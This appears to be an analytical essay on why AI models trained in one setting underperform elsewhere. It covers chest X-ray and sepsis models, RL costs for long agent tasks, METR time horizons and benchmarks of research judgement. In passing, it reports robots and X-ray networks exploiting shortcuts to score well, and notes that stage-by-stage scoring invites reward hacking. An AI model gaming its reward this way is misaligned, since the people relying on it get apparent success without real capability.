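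### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) did the classic study of these problems, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained neural networks on the NIH images, the Mount Sinai images or both, and tested them only on images left out of training. The table gives the AUCs for pneumonia.

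| Training data | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The model had an AUC of 0.931 on the combined test set from Mount Sinai and NIH, but no higher than 0.805 at either hospital separately. The combined score was higher because pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images and only 1.2% of NIH's. Mount Sinai supplied roughly nine in ten of the pneumonia cases in the combined test set, but only one in five of the other images. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

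The networks could easily tell the hospitals apart. One that Zech and colleagues trained to do this correctly identified 99.95% of NIH's images as NIH's. The metal tokens helped it do so, but covering them up wouldn't have solved the problem, because most regions of an NIH image were enough on their own to identify its source.

To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates caused the problem, the researchers built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, with the same overall pneumonia rate. When the rate was 5% at both hospitals, the AUC was 0.739 on the combined test set and 0.732 in Indiana. When it was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the combined set but fell to 0.641 in Indiana. This is stronger evidence than the original comparison because the researchers varied the rates deliberately.

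The problem can also occur within a single hospital. Mount Sinai's wards and emergency department used X-ray machines from different manufacturers, and a network could always identify whether a portable X-ray came from the wards or the emergency department. Pneumonia was more common on the wards, so the machine's manufacturer was a clue to the diagnosis.

The size of the drop in Indiana is uncertain, since only 39 of the images there showed pneumonia. The 95% confidence interval for the AUC of 0.815 runs from 0.745 to 0.885. The labels also weren't quite comparable, because Mount Sinai's counted an X-ray as positive even when the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

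### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection that can damage organs within hours. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

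Epic's sepsis prediction model had an AUC of 0.63. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model raised alarms for 18% of patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis, and only 12% of its alarms were right. It did identify 183 patients with sepsis who hadn't received antibiotics in time, or 7% of all sepsis cases.

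Moving to a new hospital explains only part of this drop. Epic had taken its labels from billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to when a doctor acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition of sepsis. His team used a clinical definition and ignored scores from after a doctor had stepped in, when a warning is no longer much use.

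Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own past records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems that had tuned the new version. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same patients. Epic had also changed the type of model and the definition of sepsis, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the tuning.

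Hospitals still needed different alarm thresholds. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to raise an alarm at a score of 14 out of 100, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could set the threshold at 37. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more patients.

Disease frequency alone doesn't explain these differences. Among the patients analysed, sepsis was less common at MetroHealth in Cleveland than at Michigan (1.8% compared with 4.1%), yet 20% of MetroHealth's alarms were correct, compared with 13% of Michigan's. The model raised no alarm for 96% of patients without sepsis at MetroHealth and 83% at Michigan. If the MetroHealth figure had also been 83%, only about 6% of its alarms would have been correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues suggest that the model is better at recognising infections patients already have when they arrive than those that develop during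 a complicated stay, which are more common at specialist centres like Michigan's.

### Whether the drop has shrunk

Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022) reviewed 86 algorithms in *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*. On outside data, 81% did worse, 49% lost at least 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 24% lost at least 0.10. The median loss was therefore just under 0.05. Suleman and colleagues found a median AUC drop of about 0.03 in more recent studies of CT and MRI, but only six studies met their criteria.

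Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues trained models on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, tested them on the NIH and Stanford collections, and compared them with models trained on those collections. Averaged over seven labels, the Boston models' AUCs were only 0.009 to 0.027 lower. The corresponding gap for Zech and colleagues' pneumonia models was 0.033 at NIH and 0.107 at Mount Sinai.

The drop in AUC has therefore probably shrunk, at least for common findings on chest X-rays. Some of the improvement may come from more data, since the Boston training set was about twice the size of NIH's. Sharper images also raised the Boston models' scores at the other hospitals by 0.008 to 0.015. But AUC doesn't measure whether an alarm threshold still suits the new hospital, and the threshold was one of the remaining problems with Epic's model.

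An average is also a poor guide to how a model will perform at a particular hospital. *Diagnostic Performance of Machine Learning for Systemic Lupus Erythematosus* (2026) found an average sensitivity of 90% in studies that tested on outside data, almost the same as the 92% in studies that didn't. But the 95% prediction interval for sensitivity in a new setting ran from 32% to 99%. In *Machine Learning for Parkinson’s Disease Biomarkers* (2026), one model based on brain scans did slightly better at another hospital, while the AUC of a model based on voice recordings fell from 0.98 to 0.78.

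### Training without moving the records

Federated learning lets hospitals train a model together without pooling their records. The model travels and the records stay where they are:

1. The hospitals agree on the task, the labels and the design of the model.
2. A central server sends each hospital the same copy of the model.
3. Each hospital trains its copy on its own records for a short time.
4. Each hospital sends back the new parameters, without any scans or patient files.
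5. The server averages the parameters and sends out the result, and the cycle repeats from step 3.

The usual average gives more weight to hospitals with more records:

θ_new = Σₖ (nₖ / n) θₖ

Here θₖ stands for the parameters from hospital *k*, nₖ is its number of records and *n* is the total. Suppose three hospitals have 60,000, 30,000 and 10,000 scans, and after a round of training their values for one parameter are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 respectively. The new value is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.51. The smallest hospital has a weight of only 0.1, so the shared model may still suit its patients badly.

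Suleman and colleagues describe a study of 610,000 chest X-rays from five institutions. Jointly trained models did better on outside data than models trained at a single site. This supports training on more varied records, but the study doesn't show how well the method works in daily hospital use.

Federated learning mainly addresses privacy. Hospitals still have to convert their data to a common format, agree on what counts as pneumonia, provide staff and computers for the training, and settle who owns the resulting model. The model's parameters can also reveal something about the patients in the training data, and adding random noise to hide this tends to make the model less accurate. A model trained this way by Mount Sinai and NIH could still learn to predict pneumonia by recognising the hospital, because pneumonia would still be much more common in one hospital's images than in the other's.

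Tuning a model separately at each hospital, as Epic's customers do, is simpler and already widely used. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version of Epic's model. But local tuning doesn't transfer what the model learns at one hospital to the others, and a small hospital may have few cases to tune it on.

### The Swedish mammography trial

The strongest counterexample is a randomised trial of breast screening in Sweden, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). The trial assigned about 106,000 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI system determined whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram, and marked suspicious areas for them.

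Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings, occurred in 1.55 women per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

These rates imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. The increase of 1.4 is much larger than the fall of 0.2 in interval cancers. Some of the additional cancers may have been slow-growing and would have caused trouble much later or never, so the rise in sensitivity probably overstates the benefit to patients.

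Several features of breast screening could have helped the AI work there. Technicians take mammograms from standard angles, which leaves less room for clinics to differ. Decades of screening have produced large archives, and a biopsy or a later diagnosis can often confirm whether a woman had cancer. Screening programmes invite women by age, so cancer rates vary less between programmes than pneumonia rates do between an intensive care unit and an outpatient clinic. The high specificity matters because cancer is rare. At 98.5%, there are a little over two false alarms for each cancer found, but at 90% there would be about 15.

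Radiologists also read every mammogram and could overrule the AI. The trial therefore shows that radiologists did better with this system than without it, which is possible even if the system was less accurate in Sweden than on its developer's own data. The trial wasn't designed to measure any loss of accuracy, or to separate the effects of standard images, good labels and human readers.

### Comparison with the reality gap

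A robot policy trained in simulation and a diagnostic model trained at one hospital are both developed where data is easy to get, then used where people need them. Both can learn patterns that only work where they were trained. The simulated robots got high scores by sliding along walls, and the X-ray networks did so by recognising which hospital an image came from, neither of which helped elsewhere.

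The remedies also resemble those used in robotics. Training on several hospitals' records serves the same purpose as domain randomization, and tuning a model on local records is like setting a simulator to match a real robot. Developers can create some of the variety themselves. In one study that Suleman and colleagues reviewed, adding artificial lesions to the training scans raised a multiple sclerosis model's AUC on outside data from 0.836 to 0.933.

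But moving a model to a new hospital involves no simulator. The training scans show real patients, so more accurate physics simulation wouldn't help, and developers can't quickly collect another million cases. Mistakes also take longer to discover. The Swedish researchers enrolled their last participants in December 2022 and published the interval cancer results in January 2026.

A hospital can check a model on its own past records without waiting years. But if 1% of patients have the disease, finding 100 cases means labeling about 10,000 scans. At the earlier estimate of $20 per scan, that would cost about $200,000, and the next hospital would have to pay for its own labels.

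## Whether long computer tasks have slow feedback too

An AI agent that writes software or fills in spreadsheets needs neither a robot nor a patient, so it can get fast feedback on short tasks. If a bug takes a programmer ten minutes to fix, an agent can try a fix and a program can test it almost at once. Feedback may not be as fast or as informative on tasks that take a person days or weeks. Each attempt uses more computing, one score has to cover thousands of decisions, and the result may depend on customers or colleagues whom no simulator reproduces well.

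### What a long attempt costs

In August 2025, Mechanize, a company that builds RL tasks, published an estimate of the computing cost. *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025) started from the price of output from the language model Grok 4, then $15 per million tokens. It used the selling price as the cost because a lab that trains on its chips gives up the chance to sell output from them.

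An attempt at a task in SWE-bench Verified, an older programming benchmark, took about 20,000 tokens. Attempts at newer training tasks took about 100,000. Attempts were getting five times longer each year, so they were expected to reach 500,000 tokens within a year. The estimate assumes 64 attempts at each task and five training runs that reuse it. The last row of the table adds a task ten times longer still.

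| Tokens per attempt | One attempt | 64 attempts | Five training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | $0.30 | $19 | $96 |
| 100,000 | $1.50 | $96 | $480 |
| 500,000 | $7.50 | $480 | $2,400 |
| 5 million | $75 | $4,800 | $24,000 |

Mechanize sells expensive tasks, so it had a reason to publish these numbers. If a lab spends $2,400 on computing for each task, it makes little sense to save money by buying poor ones. The arithmetic is still sound, but the result depends on the token price. The longest task in the table would cost $8,000 over five runs at $5 per million tokens, and $80,000 at $50. Epoch AI points out that the price of a given level of capability falls quickly, but labs mostly train their newest models, which benefit less from this.

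The number of attempts is also uncertain. A blog post from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimated that the computing for a hard programming task costs $10 to $1,000, assuming 100 to 1,000 attempts at $0.10 to $1 each. One reader thought 10,000 attempts was more realistic, which would cost $1,000 to $10,000 at the same prices.

The philosopher Toby Ord guessed in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) that an agent needed about a million output tokens for a task that takes a person an hour and a half. At that rate, 5 million tokens equal about a day of human work. A month of full-time work would take about 107 million tokens, and five training runs would cost roughly half a million dollars. Newer models may need fewer tokens for the same work.

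Large labs can afford day-long tasks. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026. A tenth of that would pay for 79,000 day-long tasks at $24,000 each, more than three times the number of coding tasks DeepSeek used for V3.2. The same amount would pay for only about 3,700 month-long tasks, so cost becomes a serious limit at task lengths somewhere between a day and a month.

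### One score for thousands of decisions

A longer attempt also gives the model less to learn from per token. An agent that succeeds with probability *p* gets at most H(p) bits of information on average from a pass-or-fail score, however long the attempt is. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, and H(p) is the entropy formula that active learning also uses to pick out uncertain scans. The limit is one bit at a success rate of 50%, 0.14 bits at 2% and 0.01 bits at 0.1%, because an expected failure contains hardly any information.

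By contrast, a language model learning to predict text gets feedback on every token. Ord estimates that a token provides up to 16 bits early in training and about 3 bits later, once the model predicts well. Sixty-four attempts of 500,000 tokens each produce 32 million tokens. At a 2% success rate, their scores contain at most 9 bits, so each bit costs about $53. The same amount of ordinary text would provide up to 96 million bits.

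The score also doesn't show which decisions mattered. If an agent spends half an attempt on a useless detour and then succeeds, the usual group-based training makes the detour more likely too. Ord cites Steve Newman's worry that a model practising on month-long projects would learn very slowly, because each project would yield only one bit of information.

Ord notes that these numbers are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that a bit about success may be much more useful than a bit about the wording of a hasty internet comment. Practice can also supply more than one bit per attempt. AlphaZero's network, for example, learned from the search at every move as well as from the result, but most computer tasks have no such search to learn from.

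Ord thinks RL has succeeded despite these numbers because it teaches narrow skills very well, though it adds little breadth. He therefore expected fewer of the unexpected abilities that had come with GPT-3 and GPT-4. GPT-6 Astra's skill with robot arms looks like a counterexample, unless Vedder is right that OpenAI trained the model on robot recordings.

*How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, a related paper by Ord, used benchmark results from OpenAI's reasoning models to show that letting a model write 100 times as much reasoning before answering improved results about as much as 10,000 times as much RL training. Ord expected further increases in RL training on that scale to become impractical soon. Epoch AI replied that the data were limited and that RL had probably become much more efficient since those early models. It added that RL lets models do some tasks they couldn't do without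 it, however much they reasoned.

### Effective horizon length

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, built a similar concern into *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a long report on when AI might transform the economy. Cotra defined the effective horizon length as the amount of experience it takes, on average, to tell whether a small change to a model has made it better or worse. In simplified form, the computing needed for training is:

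C = F × H × N

F is the computing the model uses per second of experience, H is the effective horizon length in seconds, and N is the number of samples it needs, which grows with the size of the model. Predicting the next word has a horizon of about a second. If an eight-hour task gives no useful feedback until the end, H is 28,800 seconds, and training a model of the same size takes about 28,800 times as much computing as training it to predict the next word.

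A long task can have a short effective horizon if early feedback is informative. A chess player who loses a queen for nothing can tell that the move was bad before the game ends. Cotra also considered that a model might learn most of what it needs from short-horizon tasks and then need only a little training on long ones. The formula therefore predicts slow progress on long tasks only if early feedback is uninformative and skills from shorter tasks don't carry over.

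### How long the tasks have become

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has measured progress on long tasks since 2025. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled people first do the tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. Each AI agent then gets six attempts at each task. METR fits a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the time *t* that the task takes a person, which can be written as:

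P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. The horizon measures difficulty, and agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can do.

GPT-5, from August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that means 40 hours, the horizon has grown about 17-fold since GPT-5. It now doubles every 3.6 months, compared with about seven months in METR's original measurements.

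This is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the slow-feedback argument. If every useful score had to come from the end of a full-length task, the number of scores a lab could get from the same amount of computing would have fallen about 17-fold. But labs have also spent more on computing, and they publish little about how much of it goes to RL, so it is unclear how much of the growth came from the extra spending.

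The exact horizons are uncertain. METR's previous set of tasks was unreliable above 16 hours, and Faisal notes that most of the human times in the new set are estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human times could change a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. The trend could still be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, because those tasks would then look shorter than they are.

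Some doublings are also harder than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This easy stretch can't explain the growth since GPT-5, which came after it.

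### How short practice can help with long tasks

Suppose a long task consists of five-minute steps, and one uncorrected mistake ruins it. If an agent gets each step right with probability *q*, it completes *n* steps with probability qⁿ. At 99% per step, it has an even chance of completing 69 steps, or 5.7 hours of human work. At 99.9%, it has an even chance of completing 693 steps, or about 58 hours. Practice on five-minute tasks could therefore make the tasks an agent has an even chance of completing ten times longer, even if it never practices on long ones. An agent that also learns to notice and fix its own mistakes could complete even longer tasks.

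GPT-5's results suggest that careless mistakes are only part of the problem. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt failed at random half the time, only about 3% of tasks would have the same result six times in a row. GPT-5 apparently lacked some skill or knowledge needed for the tasks it always failed. Practice on short tasks could supply it only if those tasks required it too.

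The timing of progress also suggests that skills carry over from short tasks to long ones. In early 2026, Barber and Denain's interviewees said training was moving towards long tasks. By May, METR had added a warning that the latest models' horizons could be too long for its tasks to measure reliably. Models may therefore have learned to complete tasks longer than most of those they practised on, although labs keep their training tasks secret. However, one seller of training tasks told Barber and Denain that skills learned in mathematics carry over less well than those from other subjects.

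Some long projects are also easier to score than their length suggests. Rebuilding a Call of Duty game took three months, but the agents could check each function separately within seconds. METR excludes work that people could easily split into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't count as a thousand-hour task. It is more interested in tasks like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a problem that you can understand only if you remember the earlier ones.

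### Scores along the way

Developers can shorten the effective horizon by scoring intermediate stages. Suppose a task has ten stages, an agent has a 68% chance of passing each one, and any failure ends the attempt. The agent completes the task about 2% of the time, so a single score at the end provides 0.14 bits of information. A record of which stage the agent reached shows roughly where the attempt went wrong and provides about 2.8 bits, nearly 20 times as much.

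Another advantage of computer tasks is that developers can save the exact state of a machine and start new attempts from there. If the last tenth of a 500,000-token task is the hard part, 64 attempts at that part alone would cost $48 instead of $480, plus the cost of having the model reread the earlier work. For a robot to practise only the last fold of a T-shirt, someone would have to make the earlier folds by hand each time.

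A third method is to train a model to forecast the final result from an unfinished attempt, as AlphaZero's network did from a board position. Developers can then stop attempts that are likely to fail. But the accuracy of the forecasts depends on the finished attempts the model was trained on, so developers still need to run some attempts at a new kind of long task to the end.

Intermediate scores work best when people know the right stages in advance. For a website, developers can check that the database works before the agent starts on the payment page. But when an agent investigates an unexplained crash, the right approach may look like a waste of time until near the end, and rewarding visible progress would discourage it. Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from a partial-credit score, even if the score could take billions of values. Scoring each stage also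 gives the model more opportunities for reward hacking.

### Office work and the people in it

Lee argues that the sim-to-real gap also applies to office work, because lawyers, architects and salespeople deal with other people and with events outside the computer, which are almost impossible to simulate. Lee thinks this is why AI has changed those professions much less than programming, and why large disruptions to them are unlikely in 2027 or 2028.

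Slow adoption may explain some of that difference, since a law firm may avoid an AI lawyer for reasons other than quality. The part of the argument that concerns skill is easier to judge from what developers can copy.

Developers can copy office software fairly well. Barber and Denain describe imitations of Airbnb, Excel and the Bloomberg terminal, a financial data service. In one, an agent has to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city for certain dates, and a program checks the answer. Excel follows exact rules just as chess does, so a faithful copy has almost no reality gap. But many copies aren't faithful. One lab researcher complained that developers often have AI write a buggy website, and that many of the resulting environments are useless. Developers can fix this with enough money and care.

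People are harder to copy. The usual substitute is a simulated user, a second language model told to play someone such as a customer who wants to return a pair of shoes. It answers immediately and can repeat the conversation 64 times, and a program can check whether the agent issued the right refund. But if the simulated customer always gives the order number when asked, the agent never practises helping someone who has lost it.

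Suppose a fifth of real customers behave in ways that simulated ones never do. An agent that succeeds with 90% of ordinary customers and 30% of unusual ones will score 90% in simulation but 78% with real customers. If more practice in simulation raises its success with ordinary customers to 99%, it will still succeed with only 85% of real ones, and nearly all its remaining failures will involve behaviour it has never seen. Developers could measure this gap by comparing several agents' scores with simulated and real users, as Kadian and colleagues did with navigation robots. Recorded conversations could help make the simulated users more realistic.

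Many office tasks also lack an answer that a program can check. For these, developers write a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each, and have a language model grade the work against it. A rubric for a sales proposal might give points for stating the price, giving a delivery date and answering the client's questions. Grading this way is quick and allows partial credit, but it can't measure whether the client will sign, which may not become clear for months. One researcher told Barber and Denain that even in programming, many solutions pass the tests but some are better designed than others.

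METR has found evidence of this gap. The agents it tested did substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scores. They also did worse on messier tasks. Real jobs are messier than METR's tasks, which come with full instructions and clear criteria for success.

### Results on real work

OpenAI has compared its models' scores with their usefulness to its own staff. In September 2026, *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) described a system that could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Two months later, OpenAI reported that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours (Udinmwen, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026). OpenAI's models do worse on tasks from its employees than on the more easily checked tasks in METR's original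 set, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

The agents handled 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex tasks that involved writing inference code, the software that runs trained models. A program can test whether this software is fast and correct, so a lack of automatic scores doesn't obviously explain the failures.

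Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the difference between benchmarks and real work by comparing horizons at an 80% success rate. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam derived the longer horizons from the models' scores on a general capability index rather than from METR's own measurements. Some real assignments may also be impossible to complete as written. If 15% are, an agent has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, which makes its horizon look much shorter. The gap is probably real, but these ratios are unreliable estimates of its size.

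Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work, graded the results by hand and found that none met the standard it expects of employees, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 scored about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks, but Astra scored 17 percentage points lower than Fable on the real tasks. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for first attempts and miss the most important findings. These failures have more to do with judgement than with dealing with people, so they support the argument about scoring more than Lee's argument about simulation.

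### Comparison with robots

The hardware problems of robotics mostly disappear on a computer. Nobody has to put anything back after an attempt, nothing wears out, and a lab can copy the same starting point thousands of times. Developers can run more attempts by renting more chips, without building robot stations or hiring people to watch them.

Long computer tasks still have slow feedback. An agent that works four times as fast as a person would take ten hours to finish a task that takes a person 40, whereas AlphaZero finished a chess game in four seconds. A lab can run all 64 attempts in a round at once, but 100 successive rounds of training would still take six weeks. Faster chips would shorten those rounds.

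Computer tasks can have slow feedback when they depend on other people. If a contract negotiation takes a month because the other side needs time to consider each offer, an agent can complete only about 12 real negotiations a year. Simulated negotiators remove the wait, but the agent then learns how they respond, much as a robot trained in simulation learns how simulated cloth folds. Developers can correct a cloth simulator by weighing and stretching real cloth. Correcting a simulated negotiator is harder because a real one may respond differently after learning that the other side is an AI.

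## Research tasks, where results take days or years

A computer can usually check a formal proof within minutes, but a clinical trial can take years because it has to continue until enough patients have recovered or fallen ill. The table shows roughly how many results researchers could get in a year if they waited for each one before starting the next experiment.

| Kind of research | Wait for one result | Example | Successive results in a year |
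|---|---|---|---|
| Checked proof | Minutes | 10 minutes | over 50,000 |
| Small machine-learning experiment | Hours | 2 hours | about 4,400 |
| Large training run | Weeks | 6 weeks | 8 |
| Laboratory assay, such as a test on living cells | Days to months | 2 months | 6 |
| Clinical trial | Years | 3 years | one every three years |

Running experiments in parallel can replace some of these rounds, but it takes many more experiments. Suppose chemists want to find the temperature at which a catalyst stops working, there are 1,024 possible answers, and each test takes a month. If they halve the remaining range each time, they need 10 tests and 10 months. If they run 31 tests at once, they need 62 tests and two months. To finish in one month, the shortest possible time, they need to run 1,023 tests at once.

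### Three parts of a researcher's work

Researchers carry out experiments, choose which ones to run, and judge whether an idea matters. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether removing duplicate documents from the training text improves a language model. A bug may crash the code within seconds. Whether the experiment was a good choice becomes clearer a few hours later, when the small test model has been trained and scored. Whether the idea matters may depend on whether other researchers still use it in five years, and until then the main evidence is their opinion. *TastyBench*, a proposal for measuring these skills, also separates designing experiments and interpreting results from choosing a problem.

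AI agents are already fairly good at carrying out experiments they can check by running code. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a study in which 35 laboratories let 936 agents work for twelve weeks, mostly on language models small enough for quick experiments. The agents wrote 936 studies and reviewed each other's work. Of the 62 agents in the first laboratory, 20 openly fixed mistakes in their own claims before publishing. Maier says the agents checked work reliably when they ran the code, but had few new ideas. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) adds that they still needed human guidance.

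### Choosing experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well AI chooses experiments by separating that choice from programming. The tested model describes an experiment in words. A second AI system, the same one in every run, writes the code, runs it and reports the result. The tested model then chooses the next experiment. It has 40 hours of computing on one H100, a powerful AI chip, and at most 120 hours in total.

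The eight tasks include choosing training data and making a model resist harmful prompts. Each has a numerical score that usually takes less than 10 minutes to calculate. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, had at least two attempt each task under the same conditions, and used the best human attempt as the standard. They then calculated a compute multiplier:

multiplier = C_expert(s) / C_model(s)

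Here *s* is the lower of the expert's and the model's final scores, and C is the computing each needed to reach it. If the expert finishes at a score after 40 hours and the model reaches that score after 20, the multiplier is 2.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. A run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, mostly because of the expert's salary. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no clear acceleration. Models have therefore recently improved more in how quickly they reach a good result than in how good their final result is.

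The models still had some poor habits. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was luck, whereas the strongest human researchers first measured how much scores varied between identical runs and ignored improvements smaller than that variation.

None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component that was new to the literature. None of the human submissions did either, so the tasks may not have required one. Owen and Bye (2026) set a harder test of invention in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asking models to find a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing.

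### Judging proposals

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested judgement without running experiments. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for AI safety research. For each research question, four experienced researchers separately scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only comparisons in which the researchers were confident and the scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs of proposals, each with a preferred one.

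Researchers from the other discussion pair would have agreed with these labels an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and most models were close to the 50% expected from guessing. With only 92 pairs, a model that guesses will usually score between 40% and 60%, so the ranking of the models is unreliable.

Even a perfect judge would not match every label, because the researchers who set the labels make mistakes. If each pair of proposals has a right answer, and the two groups of researchers make mistakes independently and equally often, 77% agreement means each group is right about 87% of the time. Under the same assumptions, Fable 5 is right about 64% of the time.

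Fable 5's mistakes were also spread unevenly. It agreed with 69% of the labels on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. If these pairs were among the 92, it got only about 4 of the other 18 right, which is worse than guessing. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when two proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how closely each one answers it. Such a model may detect real differences between proposals but choose the wrong one.

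### Measured outcomes and opinions

The two results may differ because *TasteVal* scores choices by a measured outcome, while *TASTE* scores them by opinion. AI companies can give a model millions of problems with measurable outcomes to practise on, but experienced researchers can judge only a limited number of proposals. If so, models should be better at tasks scored by measured outcomes.

The studies tested different models, but that can't explain the whole gap. Claude Opus 5 scored near chance on *TASTE*, yet it did about as well as the best experts on four of the *TasteVal* tasks, with a multiplier of 1.12.

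A more serious difference is that models could learn from their mistakes in *TasteVal*. After a poor first experiment, a model saw the result and could try something else, but in *TASTE* it had to judge proposals that nobody had carried out. To see how much the score helped, Jaffe and Sherburn hid it in those four tasks. The models could still run experiments but had to find their own way to measure progress, and Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop could be due to chance, and the comparison is unfair to the model because the experts had worked with the score visible. Still, the result suggests that a visible score explains part of the models' success, and that they can do useful research without one.

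The researchers in *TASTE* also had an advantage over the models because they could discuss their judgements, as a reader pointed out on LessWrong. Their estimated agreement with each other was only 53% before the discussions. Discussion and the confidence filter together raised it to 68%, and Baig and colleagues then removed the closest comparisons. Letting several models discuss the proposals would show how much discussion matters.

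The research subject may matter too. Whether a proposal for reducing the risks of future AI systems works depends on what those systems will be like, which is harder to predict than whether a change to the training data will improve a score.

Work at Anthropic offers a possible counterexample. The blog post *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack* reports that judges preferred Claude Opus 4.7's proposed next step to the human researcher's in 50% of cases, and Claude Mythos's in 60%. These figures reflect judgements of the steps rather than measured outcomes. Choosing the next step in a project already under way may be easier than comparing whole projects, regardless of how the choice is scored.

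The best evidence on opinion scores comes from a much larger study, Evans (2026), *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, in which 6,749 scientists rated AI-generated ideas based on their own papers. General AI models agreed only weakly with the scientists. But a small model trained on the scientists' ratings did up to 27% better than the leading models, and agreed with people about as well as human peer reviewers agree with each other. A model can therefore learn to predict opinion if there are enough ratings, which fits the view that the shortage of labels is the problem. However, the highest-rated ideas may not be the best. The scientists preferred ideas that resembled their own and valued likely ideas over new ones, so a model trained to produce ideas they would rate highly would probably learn to be conventional.

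In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI tested leading models on its own work, and they met 65% of the criteria that it would apply to an employee's work. The models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. If choosing experiments were always easier for AI than judging ideas, as *TasteVal* and *TASTE* might suggest, one would expect nearly the reverse.

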